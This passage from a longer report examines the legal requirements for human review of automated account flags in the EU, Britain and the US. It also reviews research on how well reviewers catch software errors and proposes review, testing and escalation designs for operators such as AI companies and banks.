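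It is less certain whether the draft covers systems that flag drivers for fraud, because it excludes systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. A ride-hailing company could argue that this exclusion applies to its fraud detection. That argument seems weak if the system also suspends the drivers it flags, because it is then helping to decide whether they can work as well as protecting assets.

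**Banks.** Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Commission would apply the exception only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose, for example when it looks for forged payslips or suspicious patterns in loan applications. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. They usually don't need the exception, since they don't assess creditworthiness. But if a bank links its anti-money-laundering system to its credit scoring, the combination may be high-risk.

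Point 6, on law enforcement, doesn't normally apply to banks. It covers systems that the police or similar bodies use, or that others use on their behalf. In the Commission's view, a firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to is acting on its own behalf.

The fraud exception applies only to point 5(b). A bank's software can flag a customer for fraud and freeze her rent money without being high-risk, but a benefits agency's software that flags her claim for fraud is high-risk even if it only sends the claim to a case handler.

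**Social platforms.** Content moderation is usually not high-risk, because no point in Annex III covers it. The draft lists a moderation tool among its examples of systems that are not high-risk, but that example concerns only point 1(b), on sorting people by sensitive characteristics with biometric data. The Commission reasons that a tool that scans posts and pictures for illegal content doesn't sort anyone by biometric data. The example doesn't exempt moderation tools altogether, and a platform that used the same tool to evaluate its own workers would come under point 4(b).

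Annex III does not cover an AI company that searches its own users' conversations for signs of planned violence, as long as it acts on its own behalf. It does apply if the system serves one of the purposes in point 6 and a police force either delegates the work to the company or asks for its help in a specific case. Annex III can also cover systems the police use themselves. For example, the Commission classes as high-risk a law-enforcement system that monitors online posts and flags users for possible extremist ties.

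A provider can exempt an Annex III system under Article 6(3) only if the system does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Mayer Brown, stresses that a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and so can't count as preparation.

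Most account-flagging systems can't use this exemption, because it excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's reliability, behaviour or similar traits using personal data, which includes scoring how likely a claimant is to be a fraudster. Some supporting tools could qualify, such as one that spots duplicate reports. But the Commission would assess connected tools together if their joint output materially influences the decision, so splitting a flagging system into parts that might each qualify alone doesn't exempt it.

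The exemption for tools that look for patterns in past decisions could cover software that audits reviewers' work, provided it doesn't profile the reviewers. Such a tool must not replace or influence a finished human assessment without "proper human review". The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the original evidence as well as the tool's output. It adds that the tool should give information about each discrepancy and not merely flag it, which would be a sensible standard for any flag.

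General-purpose systems can also become high-risk. Paul Weiss (2026), another law firm, points out that a provider that markets a chatbot for every kind of work can't rely on a line in its terms of service that forbids high-risk uses. The exclusion has to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials. If a benefits agency sets a general-purpose chatbot that is not high-risk to screen claims, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties in addition to its own.

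### When the AI Act's duties begin

The rules for the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the EU published on 24 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, listed in Annex I, will apply from 2 August 2028. Account-flagging systems would nearly always come under Annex III.

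The delay lasts longer for systems already in use. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that goes on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A gig-work platform could therefore run an old flagging system for years without these duties. However, flagging systems need frequent changes to keep up with fraudsters, and some of those changes may count as substantial. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

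The Omnibus also gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole supervision of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An AI company's flagging system may well be in the second group.

### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to all five kinds of operator when they handle the data of people in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing income or access to a bank account easily meets that standard, but losing a chatbot account may not, unless the user depends on it for work.

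An operator can make such decisions by software alone only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Where the operator relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So Article 22 doesn't always require human review before a decision takes effect. A bank may be able to justify freezing an account instantly and automatically, but it will usually have to make a human reviewer available afterwards.

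In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by stating that it can apply even if a person could have made the decision. Paul Weiss noted in July 2026 that the changes to the GDPR were still going through a separate legislative process.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In joint guidance from 2018, European data-protection authorities explained that an operator can't avoid the article by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The employee who confirmed the driver's suspension with one click had none of that data.

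**The SCHUFA ruling.** In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to scores that someone else acts on. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the rest as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

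The Court ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court reasoned that if Article 22 applied only to the lender, people would lose their protection, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

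A vendor that sells fraud scores to banks or platforms could, like SCHUFA, be making automated decisions itself if its customers close nearly every account that scores above 0.9. The Court did not define "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling would still apply if customers overruled one score in ten. The Court also did not rule on a single company whose staff follow their own software, though much the same reasoning seems to apply. DWP's approach would be fairly safe under this ruling, because its employees don't see the score and so are unlikely to draw strongly on it.

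**Uber and Ola.** The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case involving a single company on 4 April 2023, some months before SCHUFA. Unlike the lower court, it was not convinced that the two employees who had to approve each of Uber's fraud deactivations had much more than a symbolic role. Uber had not shown the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken with the drivers in person. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

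In a ruling the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied similar reasoning to drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Ola had to tell drivers how it produced them. Article 22 can therefore apply to a score before anyone loses an account, if the score affects how much work a driver gets.

These rulings put the burden on the operator. Uber could name a procedure involving two people, but it couldn't show what they had contributed. An operator that wants to rely on human review in court needs records of what its reviewers looked at, and probably examples of cases where they disagreed with the system.

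Britain has since written a similar test into its own version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it. The Act allows more such decisions than before, but the person affected can still ask for human intervention.

From 10 July 2027, Article 76 of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will allow banks to use automated processes but require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to refuse or end a customer relationship. This more specific rule will fill much of the gap that the AI Act leaves for money-laundering flags.

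### Workers' accounts under the Platform Work Directive

The strictest rule applies to gig work. Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. Unlike GDPR Article 22, it has no exception for contracts or consent.

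The rule would prevent platforms from suspending first and reviewing later. The paragraph makes no exception for emergencies, so a platform that wants to suspend a driver for suspected fraud at three in the morning needs someone on duty at that hour.

The directive also covers the quality of review better than the AI Act does. Platforms must have enough people to oversee the effects of their automated systems, and those people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Article 10 protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating how decisions made or supported by these systems affect workers.

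Article 11 adds a right to an explanation and a review. A platform must give written reasons for restricting, suspending or terminating an account by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

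Member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law, and as of early October 2026 they still have eight weeks. Some national laws already overlap with it. Spain's "Rider Law" of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees and gives works councils a right to information about the algorithms that affect working conditions, but it does not require a human to decide on each suspension.

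If a member state is late in transposing the directive, workers generally can't use it to sue a private company until national law gives effect to it, although the Commission can take the member state to court. In the meantime, a suspended driver would have to rely on the GDPR and any protections in national employment law.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to GDPR Article 22. Whether a person must review a flag depends on the sector, the state and sometimes the city.

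Public benefits have some of the oldest protections. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before it cuts off their payments. Since 1988, federal law has also restricted computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to find people who may not be entitled to benefits. An agency generally can't cut someone's benefits based on a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person notice and a chance to contest it.

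A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, however complicated its model, but doesn't have to involve a person. Social platforms and AI companies have even more freedom. No general federal law requires them to have a person review a ban, and section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

California comes closest to the European approach. From 1 January 2027, businesses must comply with its privacy regulations on automated decisions if they use such technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and work, including the suspension of independent contractors. The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information,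 and has the authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer.

Since 2025, a Seattle law has required companies to investigate fairly before deactivating an app-based worker and, except in cases of egregious misconduct, to give the worker 14 days' notice.

### Who needs a human decision, and when

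The table covers the main rules. "On request" means software can act first if one of the exceptions to GDPR Article 22 applies.

| Operator | Decision | Is a human required? | At what point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, EU | Banning a user | Only if the ban affects the user significantly | On request |
| Social platform, EU | Removing a post or suspending an account | Yes, for complaints under the Digital Services Act | After the user complains |
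| Bank, EU | Freezing an account for suspected fraud | Yes, if software acted alone | On request |
| Bank, EU | Ending a customer relationship over money-laundering risk | Yes, from 10 July 2027 | As part of the decision |
| Lender, EU | Refusing a loan because of a credit score | Yes, if software acted alone; AI Act oversight from 2 December 2027 | On request; oversight while the system is in use |
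| Gig-work platform, EU | Restricting, suspending or terminating a worker's account | Yes, under national laws due by 2 December 2026 | Before the decision takes effect |
| Benefits agency, EU | Flagging a claim for investigation | AI Act oversight from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older systems | While the system is in use |
| DWP, Britain | Refusing a benefit advance | Yes, if software acted alone; DWP has staff decide anyway | On request by law; before the decision in practice |
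| Benefits agency, US | Cutting benefits after a computer match | Verification, notice and a chance to contest | Before the cut |
| Lender, US | Refusing credit | No general federal requirement, but it must give reasons | None |
| Gig-work platform, California | Suspending a contractor by software alone | Yes, from 1 January 2027, if the platform offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | On appeal |
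| Social platform or AI company, US | Banning a user | No general federal requirement | None |

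## Whether human review catches the system's mistakes

Laws that require human review assume that reviewers can tell when the software is wrong, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that they usually can't. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff can use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches protects people from a bad algorithm.

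### The case against relying on reviewers

According to the research Green reviews, people often follow software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule defendants' risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of the software's output don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong answer more.

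Green thinks reviewers miss the system's mistakes partly because of the job they are given. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and an agency usually adopts software because it predicts better than the staff who are then asked to catch its errors.

Green also objects that reviewers can make a poor system look acceptable. If a person has the final say, the agency faces fewer questions about the software and can blame that person when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong face. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the investigators did a poor job, but he holds the chief and the vendors responsible for giving them such a system.

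Green doesn't want to leave decisions to software alone. He would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to publish the justification for public review and approval. If people constantly have to overrule a system, he would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

### Staff who overruled wrong scores

Green mentions one study with contrary evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that uses county records on a family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some scores too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores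 should have been, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Hotline staff corrected many of the scores that were too low. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 should have been higher, they sent almost 60% of the cases for investigation, compared with around 30% of other cases in that range. Social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the under-scored cases for services, but only 15% of the others. The hotline staff had apparently noticed real problems that the score didn't reflect.

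Staff were not as good at correcting scores that were too high, which is the error that hurts a wrongly flagged user. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of cases with that label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score just below the cut-off is still high.

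De-Arteaga and her colleagues couldn't test why the staff did so well, but they suggest two reasons. The staff could hear the call and look up the county's records themselves, so they had correct information even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to do the job before the software arrived. An operator that hires all its reviewers after installing a flagging system doesn't have the second advantage.

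### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

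| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI's help than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When the same researchers had people identify birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

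The results varied widely between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, as in many flag reviews. Very few experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment on whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had taken an arithmetic test and played a game about repaying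 money. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

One group of 460 participants had no AI. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups with an AI followed its advice equally often.

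Neither the group with the fair AI nor the group with the generic one followed the advice closely. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. But the advice still affected the outcome. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, and participants with the generic AI discriminated against women.

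The professionals in this experiment had the same facts about the applicants as the AI. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had more information than the software, and they caught many of its mistakes. The best reply to Green may be that a reviewer can help when she has information the software lacks, such as that a bridge was closed or that a customer is treasurer of the ski club. She is much less likely to help if she only looks at the same data again.

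### Language models and reviewers since 2025

Most of those experiments used AI that produced a score or a yes-or-no answer. A language model can also search for evidence and write out its reasoning, which gives a reviewer more to check but can make the model's answer more persuasive.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, paid online workers checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and the workers 75.1%. The majority verdict of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then used the AI's verdicts where its confidence was high and gave people the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority 71.3%. This division of work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

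The researchers also gave groups of workers different amounts of help with the hard sentences. Workers who saw only search results and quotations improved from 69.3% to 73.3% accuracy. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right but worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. With majority voting among workers who saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy and made nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI alone.

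When the researchers repeated the test with more practised workers, showing evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. An interface that suits new reviewers may therefore not suit the same team once they have more practice.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to point out only what an earlier recommendation had missed. They rewarded the model based on how much adding its information to the recommendation could improve a decision. In a content moderation task, the earlier recommendation came from one group of human raters, and the model looked for things in the post that this group gave too much or too little weight. The researchers report that the model's signals improved people's decisions in a controlled study. A bank could try the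 same approach by having a model search a customer's file for facts that the fraud score doesn't use.

There is very little public evidence from real fraud or moderation teams. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 papers and other sources. Only three of the 18 on fraud and investigation included evidence from analysts or other users, and only one of the 14 on moderation had substantial evidence of that kind. None of the fraud sources gave a clear cost or processing time per decision. Gabani did the survey alone and notes that operators have good reason to publish little, because fraudsters would also read it.

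### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong flag even though the evidence contradicts it, or to miss a danger because the software didn't flag it. According to research Green cites, training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that people seem more prone to it when they diagnose something that is already true than when they predict what someone will do. If so, reviewers may trust the software too much about whether a driver padded his fares, and too little about whether a user will become violent.

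Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. After many false alarms, people stop taking alarms seriously. In the AI company's queue, which has 111 harmless accounts for every dangerous one, a reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Hospitals have had this problem for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of warnings. Much of this was reasonable because many of the warnings didn't matter, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss a warning that does.

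People also miss targets more often when they are rare, even when trying to find them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for an object in a series of pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading conversations is a different task, but it may be optimistic to assume that reviewers catch 95% of the dangerous accounts in a queue where few accounts are dangerous.

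Reviewers can also agree with the software more readily when its answer fits their prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants did this, although in their measurements personal preferences mattered about as much without AI as with it. In a University of Washington experiment on hiring, people's choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The Allegheny study found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for Black families than for white ones. An operator can look for selective agreement by comparing how often its reviewers overrule the software for different groups of users.

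Time pressure makes all of this worse, because agreeing with the software is usually quicker than investigating. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) gives some idea of what busy people do. It covers academic reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference that barred some of them from using language models. Of 732 people under the ban, 165 admitted using one anyway. Reviewers who acknowledged improper or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the rules.

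Finally, the material can harm reviewers. Moderators may spend their working day looking at killings, child abuse and self-harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. That harm is reason enough to protect reviewers, but it may well affect their accuracy too. A distressed reviewer might stop reading a conversation too early, or grow so used to violent talk that a real threat looks ordinary.

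### Remedies and the evidence for them

In one approach, the reviewer records her own verdict before seeing the software's conclusion, and can then change her mind. Although generally sceptical, Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved decisions. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which it reduced over-reliance on AI.

If the queue contains only flagged accounts, however, reviewers know the software flagged each one even when the score is hidden. DWP's random control group avoids this problem. An AI company could use one too, but its staff would then read private conversations of people nobody suspected of anything.

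A reviewer also needs some guidance on where to look in a three-month conversation. The operator could show her the passages that triggered the flag, with the surrounding messages, and leave out the score. This would resemble the evidence-only help that worked best for new workers in the DeepMind study.

The operator can test reviewers by adding cases with known answers to the queue and checking how reviewers handle them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The method should help with rare dangers, because it shows reviewers more examples and gives the operator enough cases to measure their accuracy.

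The AI company has 90 dangerous accounts a month and 17 reviewers, so each reviewer sees only about five. Each also handles about 600 flags a month. If 2% of those were dangerous accounts planted as a test, a reviewer would see 12 more. If she caught 11, her score would be 92%, but with so few cases her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%, so disciplining her for the miss would be unfair. The whole team would see 204 planted accounts, enough to estimate its overall catch rate to within a few percentage points.

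Cases planted to test reviewers should include harmless accounts that the software wrongly flagged, or reviewers will learn that confirming every flag is the safe answer. The planted cases also have to look real, because if reviewers can recognise them, the results show only how carefully reviewers work when they know they are being watched.

In **double review**, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settles any disagreement. The DeepMind results support the basic idea. Majority voting raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points across all the sentences, and by about nine points on the hard ones when workers had evidence to look at. But those votes used about five or six workers per sentence, so two reviewers would probably gain less.

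Reviewing every flag twice would double the AI company's 2,018 hours of work. The company could instead give a second review to a random 5% of flags, to measure quality, and to every case that might lead to a ban or a police referral.

Moving reviewers between queues limits how long anyone spends with the worst material and may keep them more alert, but it gives them less practice on each queue. The online workers in the DeepMind study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice, and a reviewer who changes queue every two weeks may never reach that point. Rotating within the day, with a few hours on violent material followed by a few on spam, would limit exposure with less loss of skill.

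A daily cap on cases gives reviewers time to disagree with the software. The argument for a cap comes mainly from research on time pressure, and it isn't clear how high the cap should be. It works only if the operator has enough staff; otherwise, managers will quietly drop it when a backlog builds up.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends this, and suggests giving people data on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment didn't test either idea. Reviewers who wrongly clear or confirm an account often never find out, which makes it hard to learn from the mistake, and feedback would at least address that problem.

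### Measuring whether reviewers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same answer. This can be misleading, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares the judgements of a person and a group of language models on whether 100 reported AI incidents involved people relying too much on AI. The two sets of judgements matched on 78 reports, and each included 37 "yes" answers.

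1. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" on 0.37 × 0.37 = 13.7% of the reports.
2. Both would say "no" on 0.63 × 0.63 = 39.7%.
3. Chance alone would therefore produce 53.4% agreement.
4. Kappa is (0.780 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or about 0.53.

Researchers usually call that moderate agreement. It is much less impressive than 78% sounds.

The difference is even greater in a queue where nearly everything is harmless. Suppose two reviewers at the AI company read the same 1,000 flags and each escalate 28, but only 14 accounts are on both lists. They agree on 972 flags, or 97.2%. They would agree on 94.6% by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. A manager who looked only at the 97.2% might not notice that the reviewers disagree about half the accounts each considers dangerous.

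A low kappa can mean that one reviewer is careless, the rules are unclear or the cases are hard. The operator has to read some of the disputed cases to find out which. Reviewers may also share the same mistakes, so a high kappa doesn't show that they are right. Planted cases are a better test of accuracy, as long as someone has independently established the right answers.

### A second AI model as first reviewer

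Some operators and researchers want a language model to look at flags before a person does. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (*FIA Framework*, 2025) designed one to take over much of the investigation of credit-card alerts, because analysts receive more than they can handle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that settle easy moderation cases and, on hard ones, give human experts reasons and point them to the relevant rules. A model can also check a moderator's written decision for vague reasoning or signs that she misunderstood the post.

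Language models could save reviewers a lot of time. In the best-documented example so far, the money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a language model wrote up an alert in 5.7 seconds. At that speed, a model could process the AI company's 10,090 monthly flags in about 16 hours. If it could safely clear half of them, it would save about 1,000 hours of human review a month, or the work of eight people.

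Evaluators who didn't know which model had produced each write-up gave this model 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. An accurate summary that leaves out an important fact can mislead a busy analyst more easily than one with an obvious mistake. The test also used only 20 alerts, all about confirmed money mules, so it doesn't show whether the model would write an equally convincing case against an innocent student.

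A second model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the AI company's second model wrongly confirms 5% of harmless accounts. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it will confirm 500 of the 10,000 wrong flags. But if both models learned from similar data and both mistake fiction for real plans, it might confirm 40%, or 4,000. The reviewer then sees two systems that appear to agree on each of those accounts, which makes her less likely to question the flags.

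Shared errors also matter when the second model searches accounts that the first did not flag. The AI company's system misses ten dangerous users a month. A second model that catches 90% of dangerous users, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would find about nine of them, but a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the first would find none.

Using a different vendor's model may reduce the overlap in errors, but this isn't guaranteed because many models learn from much of the same text. The operator can measure the overlap by giving the second model accounts whose flags people have already found to be wrong. If it flags a much larger share of these than of ordinary harmless accounts, the two models share errors.

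*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) explores whether disagreement between an AI investigator and the original fraud classifier can identify the cases that need human review. Sending only those cases to reviewers is a sensible use of limited staff time, but it misses every case in which both systems make the same mistake. The operator would still need people to review a random sample of the cases on which the two agree.

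People don't automatically make up for a model's weaknesses either. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults and six AI models compared pairs of social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a platform's rules. Cases that were hard for people tended to be hard for the models too, though people and models didn't necessarily get the same ones wrong. In the DeepMind study, people also did worse on the sentences that the AI found difficult, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's, so it still made sense to give them those sentences.

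Human reviewers may also use AI without the operator's knowledge. If they behave like the ICML reviewers who broke the ban, some will paste a conversation into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The case record will then wrongly show an independent human decision, and the user's private messages will have gone to another company. An operator would probably learn more by asking reviewers about this without threatening to punish them than by banning it, especially if it also gives them an approved tool and enough time to do the work themselves.

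## Escalation inside the organisation and the case record

A first reviewer can settle most flags alone. At the AI company with 10 million accounts, about 285 cases a month are escalated, and the company has to decide beforehand who handles them, how quickly, and what each person may decide without asking anyone else.

### How serious the case is

Speed depends on severity, so someone first has to put the case at a level. The company might use three.

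| Level | Signs | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Breach | The user breaks a rule, but nobody seems to be in danger | A man has the chatbot write insults about a neighbour. He makes no threats. | The first reviewer warns him within two working days. |
| 2. Serious | Someone could get hurt, but nothing suggests it will happen soon | Over four evenings, a man describes beating up his former manager. He mentions no date or weapon. | An investigator takes the case within one working day and reads his earlier conversations. |
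| 3. Critical | The danger is credible and may be close | A teenager uploads a photo of a rifle, names his school and writes that he will do it tomorrow. | An investigator takes the case within an hour and can call the police herself. |

A case can change level. If the man with the grudge writes on the fifth evening that his manager leaves work at six on Fridays, he has a target and a time, and the case becomes critical.

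If a user doesn't mention details such as the target, means or timing, their absence should count for much less than their presence would. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. If reviewers needed all three to escalate a case, a real attacker who left one out would stay at level 2.

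### Who decides at each step

No general law lays down an escalation path for AI companies. This is one design that could work:

| Role | What brings the case here | Time allowed | Can decide alone | Nights and weekends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | A flag in her queue | 15 minutes at level 3, four hours at level 2, two working days at level 1 | Dismiss, warn, restrict, ban for a clear breach, or escalate | One reviewer on shift at all hours |
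| Specialist investigator | Level 2 or 3, or a case the reviewer can't settle | One hour at level 3, otherwise one working day | Search for linked accounts, preserve evidence, ban; call the police in an emergency | One on call |
| Legal lead and safety lead | A proposed referral that is not an emergency, or a dispute between investigators | One hour at level 3, otherwise one working day | Approve or refuse the referral, if both agree | One of each on call |
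| Accountable executive | The leads disagree, or an investigator contests their refusal | One hour at level 3, otherwise one working day | Make the final decision, with written reasons; change the criteria | A named deputy on call |

A critical case that went through all four steps could take three and a quarter hours. That is too long if a user writes that he is on his way, so the investigator can call the police without permission. The two leads review her decision the next working day and judge it on what she knew at the time.

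Wrongly closing a critical case can cost lives, so an investigator who wants to close one should need a second investigator's agreement.

If each investigation takes four hours, the 285 cases need 1,140 hours a month, or about 12 investigators with the same slack as the reviewers. An office is open for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so if flags arrive evenly, about three-quarters come in when it is closed. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes about six people. A small operator that can't afford this might have to rely on people on call, but then a dangerous case that the software ranks as routine will wait until the office reopens.

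### OpenAI's published path

OpenAI described a similar path in April 2026. After its software flags an account, trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it a lower priority, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the small team that reviews users who plan to harm others can ban accounts itself. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that the company considers legal requirements, the severity of the breach and any earlier breaches when choosing a penalty.

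A limited number of cases are investigated further, and staff use "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. The investigators and the legal department both report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to his statement in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

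OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, a time limit for any step, the number of reviewers, or their error rate. It aims to revoke access "immediately" once it finds a bannable offence, but a flag may wait for hours or days before anyone opens it. The company also has not made clear whether the behavioural experts are its employees or whether they are available overnight.

OpenAI occasionally releases figures about its reviewers' workload. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that a new classifier for child abuse images gives each image a risk score, which helps reviewers decide what to look at first. In OpenAI's early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive images as the existing system.

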